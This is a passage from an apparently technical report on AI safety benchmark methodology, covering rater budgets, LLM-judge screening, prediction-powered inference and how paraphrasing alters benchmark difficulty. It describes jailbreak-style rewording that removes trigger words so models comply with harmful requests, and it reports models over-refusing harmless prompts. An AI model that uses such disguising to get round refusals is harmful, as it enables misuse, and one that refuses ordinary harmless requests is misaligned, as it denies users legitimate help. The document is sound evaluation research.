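Opting out can affect the quality of the ratings as well as raters' welfare. If most raters decline one category, the few who remain cast all its votes, and their shared mistakes carry more weight. The team can plan for this by recruiting extra people for the worst categories and limiting how many prompts each person reads. It can also collect fewer votes in those categories and accept a less certain result.

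### More prompts or more votes per prompt

A team with a fixed budget can collect one vote on many prompts or several votes on fewer. Most research on this choice covers human ratings used to compare AI systems, not to approve prompts, and the results conflict.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, favour rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated text, with three professional translators rating each document, and drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies. They measured a study design's stability by how often a second study put the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.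 They caution that their raters were experts, that they looked only at rankings and that other tasks may give different results.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that the number of ratings needed per item depends on the metric. They fitted a simulator to human ratings of toxic comments and offensive tweets, among other data, and used it to produce ratings for two models, one that matched the human pattern and one that departed from it slightly. They tested how easily various designs could tell the two models apart.

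One metric measured how far each model's average rating was from the human average on each item. Adding raters improved this test more than adding items, and even with 1,000 items it needed at least 25 ratings per item. Another metric counted only the items on which each model came closer to the human average. Small changes in that average rarely altered the count, so adding items helped more.

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, although a strict rater may judge hundreds of items and shift all of those items' scores in the same direction. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. They used the DICES conversations described earlier and a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, in which the same people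 rated all 20 comments in a batch.

For the distance metric, tracking raters raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the comments. On the comments, it also raised the smallest budget that gave a significant result from 500 ratings to 1,000. When Pandita and colleagues instead measured accuracy against the most common label, one rating per comment remained the best choice, but the required budget rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

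The same trade-off arises when a team estimates a defect rate. Suppose the team has a budget of 900 ordinary votes on the example benchmark and knows from gold items how accurate its raters are. The table shows the margin of error after correcting for rater mistakes.

| How the team uses 900 votes | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| One vote on each of 900 prompts | ±3.6 points |
| Three votes on each of 300 prompts, reduced to a majority | ±3.9 points |
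| Three votes on each of 300 prompts, using the vote counts | ±3.2 points |

Extra prompts help more than extra votes if the team keeps only the majority verdict, but extra votes help more if it uses the full vote counts. The counts help because a unanimous rejection is much stronger evidence of a defect than a split one. At these rates, about 91% of the prompts that all three raters reject are defective, compared with 23% of those that two of three reject.

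When a team needs a decision on every prompt, it cannot save votes by leaving prompts out. The finding about individual raters still applies, because a strict rater who votes on a third of the benchmark can affect thousands of decisions, and a confidence interval that treats those votes as independent will be too narrow. A safer design divides the work among many raters, mixes the categories each one sees and records who cast each vote. Riley and colleagues also found that rankings were much more stable when the same rater judged every system's version of a text. A team comparing two generators could likewise have the same rater judge both generators' versions of each seed.

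### Screening with an LLM judge

An LLM judge can read all the prompts for very little money. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cost Lin and colleagues about $0.0009 per judgment at mid-2025 prices, or roughly $5 for 6,000. A combined design uses the judge to decide where people should look:

1. The judge compares every prompt with the specification and flags those that may be defective.
2. Raters vote on all the flagged prompts, and the team removes those they reject.
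3. Experts read a random sample of the unflagged prompts to estimate how many defects the judge missed.
4. If they find too many, the team improves the judge's instructions, runs it on the full set again and draws a fresh sample.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of the defective prompts and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 810 prompts, of which 240 are defective. Two votes on each, with a third for disagreements, take about 1,830 votes. Including an expert audit of 300 unflagged prompts, the procedure takes about 45 hours and costs roughly $1,640. It misses about 70 defective prompts, compared with 18 under full approval, but rejects about 35 good ones instead of 346.

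Raters also read fewer disturbing prompts this way, because many of the prompts a judge flags are harmless, softened or incoherent. Raters should not know which prompts the judge flagged, or they may simply agree with it. The team can hide this by mixing flagged and unflagged prompts in one queue.

Lin and colleagues used a related method to label the 11,100 responses in HAJailBench, their jailbreak benchmark. Each response got three risk scores from 1 to 10, one each from a person, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. If the scores differed by more than two points, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the models' scores. Lin and colleagues then grouped the human scores into safe, suspicious and unsafe, and used the group with the most votes to set the final label.

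Rechecking only the flagged responses saves labour, but it cannot catch an error that the person and both models share. Lin and colleagues describe no random audit of the unflagged responses, so it is unclear how many such errors remain. In their comparison of judges, GPT-4o's agreement with the final labels (a kappa of 0.76) may also be slightly too high, because GPT-4o helped choose which labels people rechecked.

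### When the judge shares the generator's blind spots

Screening works badly when the judge accepts the generator's mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, gives an example from earlier research in which a prompt set labelled a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. A generator that defines sexual harm too broadly could produce many such prompts, and a judge that uses the same definition would approve them all.

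*Preference Leakage* (2025) lists three ways a generator and a judge can be related: they are the same model, one derives from the other, or both belong to the same model family. Choosing a judge from another developer avoids these closest relationships but does not make the judge's errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A stronger judge can therefore make fewer errors overall but share more of the remaining ones with other models.

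Extra judges do not necessarily help either. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) had three frontier models rate the severity of harmful actions by AI agents. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, but all three underrated every case in which a later step made an earlier harmful action worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge made correlated errors, and that using them in sequence brought only small gains.

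Some blind spots are easier to fix because the judge lacks only information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which a judge given the user's request but not the constraints on the answer did nearly as much damage as one given neither. A judge of benchmark prompts should therefore be given the category definition, its exclusions and, for a reworded prompt, the seed.

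The audit shows whether these measures have worked. The next table compares the judge from the example with one that shares the generator's blind spots and catches only 40% of the defects.

| | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts flagged | 810 | 690 |
| Defective prompts not flagged | 60 of 5,190 | 180 of 5,310 |
| Defects expected in an audit of 300 | 3 or 4 | 10 |

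The number of prompts each judge flags doesn't show which judge is weaker, and the smaller number might even suggest a cleaner benchmark. If an audit of 300 unflagged prompts finds ten defects, the 95% interval for the defect rate among unflagged prompts is 1.6% to 6.0%, which is clear evidence of a problem. Rare defects are harder to detect. If 30 unflagged prompts shared the same flaw, an audit of 300 would miss all of them about 17% of the time. An audit will also miss defects that the experts, like the judge, fail to recognize.

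### Prediction-powered inference

If a team needs only an estimate of the defect rate, it can have the judge label every prompt and use a random sample of human labels to correct the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. Let *f* be 1 if the judge flags a prompt and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 if an expert finds it defective and 0 otherwise. Then

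*ê* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

The first sum covers the *N* prompts that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers the *n* prompts that an expert has also labelled. The second term is the judge's average error, which the formula subtracts from the judge's estimate.

Suppose experts label 300 of the 6,000 prompts and find 15 defective, while the judge flags 41 of the same 300. The judge has overstated the rate by 26 in 300, or 8.7 points. It flags 13.5% of the other 5,700 prompts, so the corrected estimate is 4.8%. The 95% margin is

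±1.96 √(*σ*²(*f*)/*N* + *σ*²(*f* − *y*)/*n*)

where the two *σ*² terms are the variances of the judge's labels and of its errors. The correction works on average however poor the judge is, including when it shares the generator's blind spots, but a poor judge makes the margin wider.

A variant called PPI++ lets the team decide how much weight to give the judge:

*ê* = *ȳ* + *λ*(*f̄*ᴺ − *f̄*ⁿ)

Here *ȳ* is the defect rate in the expert sample, and *f̄*ᴺ and *f̄*ⁿ are the shares of prompts the judge flags outside and inside that sample. Setting *λ* to 0 leaves out the judge's flags, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The next table applies the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues to the example, using the best value of *λ* for PPI++.

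| Estimate | Judge catches 80%, flags 10% of good prompts | Judge catches 90%, flags 1% of good prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 expert labels alone | ±2.5 points | ±2.5 points |
| Judge corrected with Rogan-Gladen | ±5.1 points | ±1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.2 points | ±1.4 points |
| Expert labels needed to match PPI++ without a judge | 370 | 980 |

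The weaker judge is right about nearly 90% of the prompts, yet adding its labels with the original formula gives a worse estimate than using the expert labels alone. Even with PPI++, adding this judge improves the estimate only as much as about 70 more expert labels would, and those would cost $210. The better judge improves it as much as about 680 more expert labels, which would cost roughly $2,000.

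As in the MEMBRANE check, high agreement is weak evidence, because a judge that never flagged anything would match the experts on 95% of these prompts. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that the number of human labels a judge can save depends on the correlation between its labels and the true ones. They prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

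By the same reasoning, a judge can save more than half the labels on prompts only if it is wrong less often than prompts are defective. At a defect rate of 5%, it must be right more than 95% of the time, and at 1%, more than 99%. Prediction-powered inference therefore becomes less useful as a benchmark gets cleaner, unless the judge improves too.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when the sample is small, because the team has to estimate *λ* from the same few labels. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.06 for 300 labels but 0.21 for 25, the number each category would get if a sample of 300 were split evenly among 12. Defect labels are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

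The human labels must also come from a random sample that the team did not use to tune the judge. Pooling the labels from the screening design would break this rule, because people read every flagged prompt but only about one in 17 of the others. Even if every verdict were accurate, a plain average would put the defect rate at 22% instead of 5%, so the team has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests sending people the items the judge is least certain about, but this also requires a different formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, although newer versions allow the team to choose which items to label as labeling proceeds.

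## How paraphrasing changes a benchmark's difficulty

A team that rewords its prompts has to check separately whether each new version kept the intent and the difficulty of its seed. Reviewers can judge intent from the text, but difficulty depends on how models respond.

### Three possible outcomes

Paraphrasing adds prompts and varies their style with little effort. It also replaces wording that may have appeared in models' training data or, as in BELLS-O, wording that reflects the generator's style.

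Paraphrasing increases a benchmark's effective size by less than the number of prompts it adds, because versions of one seed share a topic and a model that refuses one will often refuse the others. By the formula for correlated voters given earlier, five wordings whose results correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent prompts. At that correlation, the 1,850 prompts made from 370 seeds in five wordings would be equivalent to about 620 independent prompts.

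The examples in this table are invented. The seed is "Write a fake sick note for my boss."

| Outcome | Example | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent lost | "How do I tell my boss that I'm ill?" | The prompt is now harmless and distorts the score |
| Intent kept, difficulty changed | "Write a doctor's letter to excuse me from work on Monday, when I was at the beach." | The prompt is valid, but models fail on it more or less often than on the seed |
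| Both kept | "Draft a fake sick note for my manager." | None |

Only the first version is defective, and the earlier formulas apply to it, with *e* as the share of paraphrases that lose their intent. The other two rows are guesses. Dropping the word "fake" may make a model more willing to help, but only testing models can confirm this, and the effect may vary between models.

### Why wording affects the response

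Some words make a model more likely to refuse, whatever the request is. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmful prompts that a model refused and replaced one alarming word with a milder synonym. Across eight open-weight models, refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, but the harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the extra answers do not seem to have been harmful. This kind of paraphrase would therefore change a benchmark's score much more if the benchmark counts every answer as a failure than if it counts only harmful responses.

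In harmless prompts that models wrongly refused, the same substitution cut refusals by 5 to 29 points, while replacing an unimportant word cut them by at most 5. Zhang and colleagues also picked 24 words that they expected to reassure a model, such as "educational", but none of the six types they tried lowered refusals. The experiment has limits: the models had at most 27 billion parameters, language models rather than people checked that the synonyms kept the meaning, and about a quarter of the harmful prompts had no milder synonym.

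Safety training may create this sensitivity. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how models can learn to refuse in response to harmless phrases that accompany harmful requests in the training data. The effect may be modest when the request is harmful. When *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately, refusal depended mostly on harm, and removing the alarming words lowered the refusal rate by only 0 to 7 points.

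A model can refuse a harmless request but accept a close paraphrase of it. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this with ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts built from 2,000 seeds. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 6% of the prompts, but by the paper's measure, 41% of those refusals were strongly inconsistent with the model's acceptance of similar prompts. Some of these inconsistencies may reflect real differences in meaning, because the automatic check that paraphrases kept the same meaning was fairly loose.

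Paraphrasing can also change a benchmark's difficulty before testing begins, because an aligned model may soften the text it rewords. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs, slang and similar expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, but it often softened the text. Ten linguists rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Of the original sentences they rated as taboo, only 15.6% were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 51.6% had become informal.

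Softening a prompt sometimes preserves its intent. One original opened with a homophobic slur and then asked about HIV risk, and all three paraphrases dropped the slur but kept the question. Those paraphrases would be defective in a hate-speech benchmark, where the slur is the harm, but in a benchmark of dangerous requests, losing an insult might change only the difficulty.

An LLM judge may overlook that a paraphrase has softened the original. Ferrara and colleagues also had six small open models rate the sentences, and several tended to put a paraphrase in the same class as its original where the linguists found the paraphrase milder. These were ordinary web sentences rather than requests, so the rates may differ for adversarial prompts.

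Finally, a paraphrase can make a prompt harder for a model that has memorised the original wording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests ten guard models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. The drop suggests memorisation, but new prompts can also be harder for other reasons.

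### The same 370 requests in five wordings

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench on five models, using five wordings of each request. The wordings were the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect version that posed the request as a hypothetical question.

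They designed the study to rule out other causes of a change. They gave every model the same text and made three of the four rewordings with translation software to avoid refusals and softening. For the paraphrases, they translated the prompts into a distant language, such as Japanese, and back into English. Only the indirect versions came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3. They ran all five models at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most probable next word each time.

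An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled all 9,250 responses. A person independently labelled 185 of them and agreed well with the judge on unsafe compliance (kappa of 0.86). The judge also compared each rewording with its seed and rated the intent as preserved in 91.9% of the paraphrases, 93.8% of the translations, 94.1% of the mixed versions and 82.4% of the indirect ones. By these ratings, about 30 paraphrases and 65 indirect versions had lost the seed's intent.

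The table shows unsafe compliance for each wording and model.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | English and Chinese | Indirect | Unsafe in at least one wording | Safe in the original, unsafe in another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
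| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

Rewording the prompts barely changed the average rate of unsafe compliance. Across the five models, the mean was 12.4% for the originals and 11.1% for the paraphrases, and it stayed between 8% and 13% for every wording. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the original for each model, 20 comparisons in all. After correction for multiple testing, six showed a significant change. Unsafe compliance fell in five of these and rose in the other, which tested GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. The tests could detect only fairly large effects, so there may be small real changes in some of the remaining 14.

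Results for individual requests were much less stable. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe response in at least one other wording. On average, testing one wording found only 53% of the requests that a model failed in at least one of the five wordings, while testing three found 85%.

Every extra wording gives a model another chance to fail, so these figures could have come from random variation alone. To test this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of each request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. No request that had been safe became unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in their text. With 370 requests, the 95% interval for the rate of such changes is 0% to 1.0%. They did not run this test on the other three models.

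The zero result doesn't rule out errors by the judge that depend on the wording. If the judge wrongly labelled 1% of safe responses as unsafe, independently for each wording, four extra wordings would make about 4% of the requests look newly unsafe. An error rate of 1% is plausible, since a second judge, GPT-4o, disagreed with the first on about 5% of a sample of 250 responses. Such errors could explain much of the 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could hardly explain the 13.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

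Loss of intent explains only part of the changes. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe compliance fell from 18.9% to 6.8% with the indirect wording. If the 17.6% of requests that lost their intent were typical of the set, losing them would have lowered the rate only to 15.6%. The rest of the drop looks like a change in difficulty, unless the lost requests were mainly ones the model had originally complied with.

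DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the indirect versions, refused them more often than the originals (85.7% against 77.3%), while the other four models refused them less often. DeepSeek-V3 may react differently to text in its own style, but one case is not enough to establish that.

Whether a rewording makes a benchmark harder or easier can depend on the scoring rule. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the requests in Chinese, its compliance rate rose from 28.6% to 41.4%, but its unsafe compliance fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. The translated requests were therefore harder by the first measure but easier by the second. The study's limit of 256 tokens per response may have cut off some answers before they became harmful.

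Harmless requests show the same instability. Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous. When a model answered the original wording of a prompt, it refused at least one other wording in 6% to 18% of cases.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) ran a larger test with HarmBench requests in 60 languages. Six of the seven models also gave harmful responses slightly less often to paraphrases than to the main versions, although results were mixed when requests were compared one by one. A HarmBench request is one direct sentence, so a paraphrase mostly restates it. Paraphrasing a long jailbreak can alter the framing that makes it work, so the difficulty may change more.

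### Whether the ranking changed

Paraphrasing changed which of the five models appeared least safe. With the original wording, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe compliance, at 18.9%. After paraphrasing, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 14.3%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 13.8%.

That new order means very little, because the gap is only half a percentage point, or 53 failures against 51. If the two results came from independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference would be about ±5 points. Both models were tested on the same requests, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but not enough here. Even if the models had different results on only two requests, chance would produce a gap that large half the time.

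DeepSeek-V3's higher failure count in the original wording could also be due to chance. It failed on 70 requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next highest, failed on 56. The gap is 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±5.4 points if the samples are treated as independent. A paired test might narrow the margin, but it would require each model's result on every request.

There is better evidence that paraphrasing made the set easier for DeepSeek-V3, whose failures fell from 70 to 51. At most 64 requests changed from safe to unsafe or back in any of the 20 comparisons. Even with 64 changes, a net shift that large in either direction would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Paraphrasing therefore probably changed DeepSeek-V3's score, but neither version of the benchmark is enough to identify the worst model with confidence.

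### AdvBench and HarmBench without their trigger words

An ordinary paraphrase keeps most of a seed's alarming language. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined how much AdvBench and HarmBench depend on such language. Both sets contain many phrases, such as "without getting caught", that make a harmful purpose obvious. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write this way.

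They also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer near-duplicates, but 16% of its prompts still had one at the looser threshold, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems.

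Keeping one prompt from each group of near-duplicates, at a threshold of 0.9, left 207 of the 520 AdvBench prompts and all 200 HarmBench prompts. If the near-duplicates in a group always produced the same result, the margin of error on a full AdvBench score would be at least 1.6 times as wide as it would be for 520 independent prompts.

Golchin and Wetter then tested ten models on the remaining prompts, first as written and then in versions without the trigger words. They repeated the test on StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the average share of prompts that drew a harmful response.

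| Benchmark | Prompts tested | Original wording | Trigger words removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The changes also revealed differences between models that had scored the same on the original prompts. On AdvBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both started at 0%. On the rewritten prompts they reached 81.2% and 95.7%, a gap of more than 14 points with a margin of about ±6. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from being tied for safest of the ten models to being the least safe.

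Rewriting the prompts could change what they measure, but a loss of harmful intent is unlikely to explain the increase in the score. Golchin and Wetter counted a response to a rewritten prompt only if it served the original harmful purpose and was usable in the real world, so a rewrite that had lost its intent would tend to lower the score.

However, GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the responses, so any misunderstanding of a request could have affected both steps. The scoring rule also differed between the two conditions, because the test of practical use applied only to the rewritten prompts. This made success harder to achieve on those prompts, so it would have reduced the measured increase.

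The trigger words alone may not have caused the increase, because the rewriting changed more than vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues studied three of the same ten models and drew on the same two benchmarks. In their study, GPT-4o's unsafe compliance rose from 5.4% to 7.0% after an ordinary paraphrase, whereas the rewriting discussed here raised it from 0.5% to 89.0% on HarmBench. Zhang and colleagues also found that single-word substitutions had little effect on harmful output, though they tested smaller models.

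A prompt rewritten to avoid setting off a refusal is itself a jailbreak. The original sets mainly measure whether a model refuses a plainly worded request, while the rewritten sets measure whether it resists a disguised one. Golchin and Wetter are right that a low failure rate on AdvBench reveals little about how a model handles determined attackers, but it can still show how the model treats someone who asks openly. A score that combined the two kinds of prompt would depend mostly on the proportion of each.

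Further rounds of rewriting raised the rates to between 90% and 100% for every model. Those rounds concentrated on prompts that had not yet worked, so the final rates measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds rather than the difficulty of a fixed set of prompts.

### What happens on question-answering benchmarks

Paraphrasing is easier to study with questions that have known answers than with harmful requests, because researchers can check whether the answer stays the same. A harmful request has no answer key, so somebody has to judge whether the paraphrase keeps the original intent.

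*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchDrift, a tool that rewords problems and records every answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper tests eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Changes were common in both directions.

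| Model and benchmark | Original wording right | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 on GSM8K | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-Hard | 26.0% | 0.8% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B on MATH-Hard | 9.0% | 0.0% | 46.6% |

In all twelve cases where a model got over 60% of the original problems right, more problems went from right to wrong after paraphrasing than from wrong to right. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the particular wording they were given.

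Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points but can lose up to 93. The worst-case score also falls as the number of rewordings grows. If each rewording broke a random tenth of the correct answers, 20 rewordings would break 88% of them at least once. Phi-4 lost 59% of its correct answers to at least one rewording, so its worst-case score of 38.2% is compatible with much smaller losses on any single rewording.

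Some rewordings also changed the task more than others. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 11.7% for adding white space. Neither change alters the correct final answer, but a problem with several questions is arguably a different exercise. Language models did all the writing, checking and marking. Using different models for these roles left the ranking of models by fragility almost unchanged, but no person checked whether the rewordings were sound.

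Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary paraphrases earlier and on a much larger scale. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, they had GPT-4o-mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and tested 34 models. Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 models scored lower, five stayed about the same and one improved. On average, models gave the same answer to every version of about 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

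The rankings, however, hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. The 34 models had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, so a fall of a few points rarely moved one past another. In the safety study, where the order at the top did change, the five models were all within 14 points of one another and had only 370 requests each. Leading models on a safety benchmark are often similarly close together, so a small change in difficulty can reorder them.

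Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, show how paraphrasing can change results on individual questions without changing the average. They tested 13 models on four question sets and had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions. The reviewers judged that 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. Yet for one small model, the most common verdict across the paraphrases differed from the verdict on the original for 23% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model's overall accuracy did not change because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

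The same cancelling probably occurs on safety benchmarks. It matters little to a developer who needs only an overall rate, but a great deal to one who uses the failures to decide what to fix.

### Memorisation or general sensitivity

Memorisation and general sensitivity to wording would have different effects. If models have memorised public prompts, paraphrasing should lower their accuracy on questions and raise their unsafe compliance with harmful requests. The effect should be strongest on old, widely copied prompts and disappear on new ones. If models are sensitive to wording in general, paraphrasing should change results in both directions, on new prompts as well as old.

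The fall in accuracy that Lunardi and colleagues observed is consistent with memorisation. They also found that more models tended to do better on the original wording when a benchmark was older, but the correlation was only −0.33. With six benchmarks, it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant. A simpler possible explanation for the fall is that GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases were less clear than the original questions, which the benchmark authors had edited.

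The results on harmful requests fit general sensitivity to wording better than memorisation. After paraphrasing, mean unsafe compliance on AdvBench and HarmBench fell slightly, although it rose for some requests. These are among the best-known safety benchmarks, so if models had memorised the prompts, unsafe compliance should have risen overall. Models were also inconsistent about harmless requests, including the newly written paraphrases in ParaGuard. Memorisation may still protect models on particular prompts, but it does not seem to be the main reason that paraphrasing changes their responses.

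A third explanation, between these two, is that models may have learned the typical vocabulary of public safety data without memorising whole prompts. Golchin and Wetter suggest something like this, because the trigger words they found in two public benchmarks mattered for models from many developers and on a third benchmark. If they are right, a paraphrase that keeps the usual alarming words protects against leaks less than a team expects, because it keeps the cues that the model learned.

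How authors choose seeds can also make paraphrases look easier. If they kept a jailbreak because it worked on some model, its success may have depended partly on the exact words, in which case almost any rewording will do worse. This can happen even when memorisation plays no role and the paraphrase is sound.

To separate these explanations, a team could write new seeds in the style of the public ones and paraphrase both sets with the same tool. If unsafe compliance rose more on the public set, that would suggest memorisation. If it changed by similar amounts on both sets, the model would more likely be sensitive to wording in general or to vocabulary that the two sets share.

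## Why reviewers miss changes in difficulty, and how to measure them

Reviewers normally don't see model responses, so they can't tell how often a prompt makes models fail. Two wordings of a request for a fake sick note could each get five approvals out of five, even if models comply unsafely with one of them ten times as often. Adding raters would make the approval more reliable but would not help detect that difference. Votes are weakly related to difficulty, because subtle prompts tend to get fewer approvals, but a unanimously approved prompt could have almost any failure rate.

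Language models are not obviously better at judging difficulty from the text. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems that were supposed to be hard, then labelled 384 of them "medium". The labels may have been correct, but that would mean the model had failed to write hard problems.

### Generated questions that passed review but were easier

The most direct evidence comes from reading comprehension. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo recreate parts of two datasets written by people. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic, and CondaQA's are about what follows from a negated statement. Both datasets use Wikipedia passages and include edited questions or passages, which test whether a model still answers correctly when a small change alters the answer.

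The model worked from the original passages, and one author checked its output against the datasets' writing guidelines. The instructions for human writers made poor prompts, so the team rewrote them repeatedly, usually checking 16 outputs each time. With the sixth version for DROP, all 16 questions passed, but only 88.7% of a larger sample did. With the best version for CondaQA, validity fell from 81.2% to 72.8% in the larger sample. Validity in the larger samples of edits ranged from 65.0% to 98.2%, depending on the type of edit.

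Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students then compared generated and human-written items in random order and chose the one that better met the guidelines. Gill and colleagues report that they generally preferred the generated edits. Across all 188 comparisons of questions and edits, the result was nearly even. The published percentages convert to about 56 wins for the generated versions, 50 for the human ones and the rest ties. Among generated items that both the researcher and the author considered valid, the generated versions won 48 to 16. This count is more relevant because only author-approved items went into the later test, but it favours the generator because it leaves out bad generated items and keeps bad human ones. By either count, the researchers did not judge the generated items to be worse overall.

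For the final test, paid annotators answered the generated questions, and the team kept those on which at least two of three agreed. Seven models then took both versions five times. The table shows their average accuracy on CondaQA and, for DROP, their average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
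| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73.9 | 79.7 | 61.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 78.3 | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 68.5 | 83.4 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.5 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 77.9 |

Every model scored 17 to 22 points higher on the generated DROP questions, and six of the seven gained about 6 to 15 points on CondaQA. A stricter CondaQA measure gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for the original passage and all its edits. On that measure, however, Gemini's score fell from 54.0% to 39.5% and Llama's from 53.0% to 40.9%.

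The rankings also changed on CondaQA, where o3-mini went from sixth to first. Kendall's tau between the two CondaQA rankings is about −0.1, so they are practically unrelated. However, the generated set had only 59 questions, and the best and worst models on it were five points apart, or about three questions, so much of the reordering could be chance. On DROP, only Claude and Gemini swapped places, and tau is 0.90.

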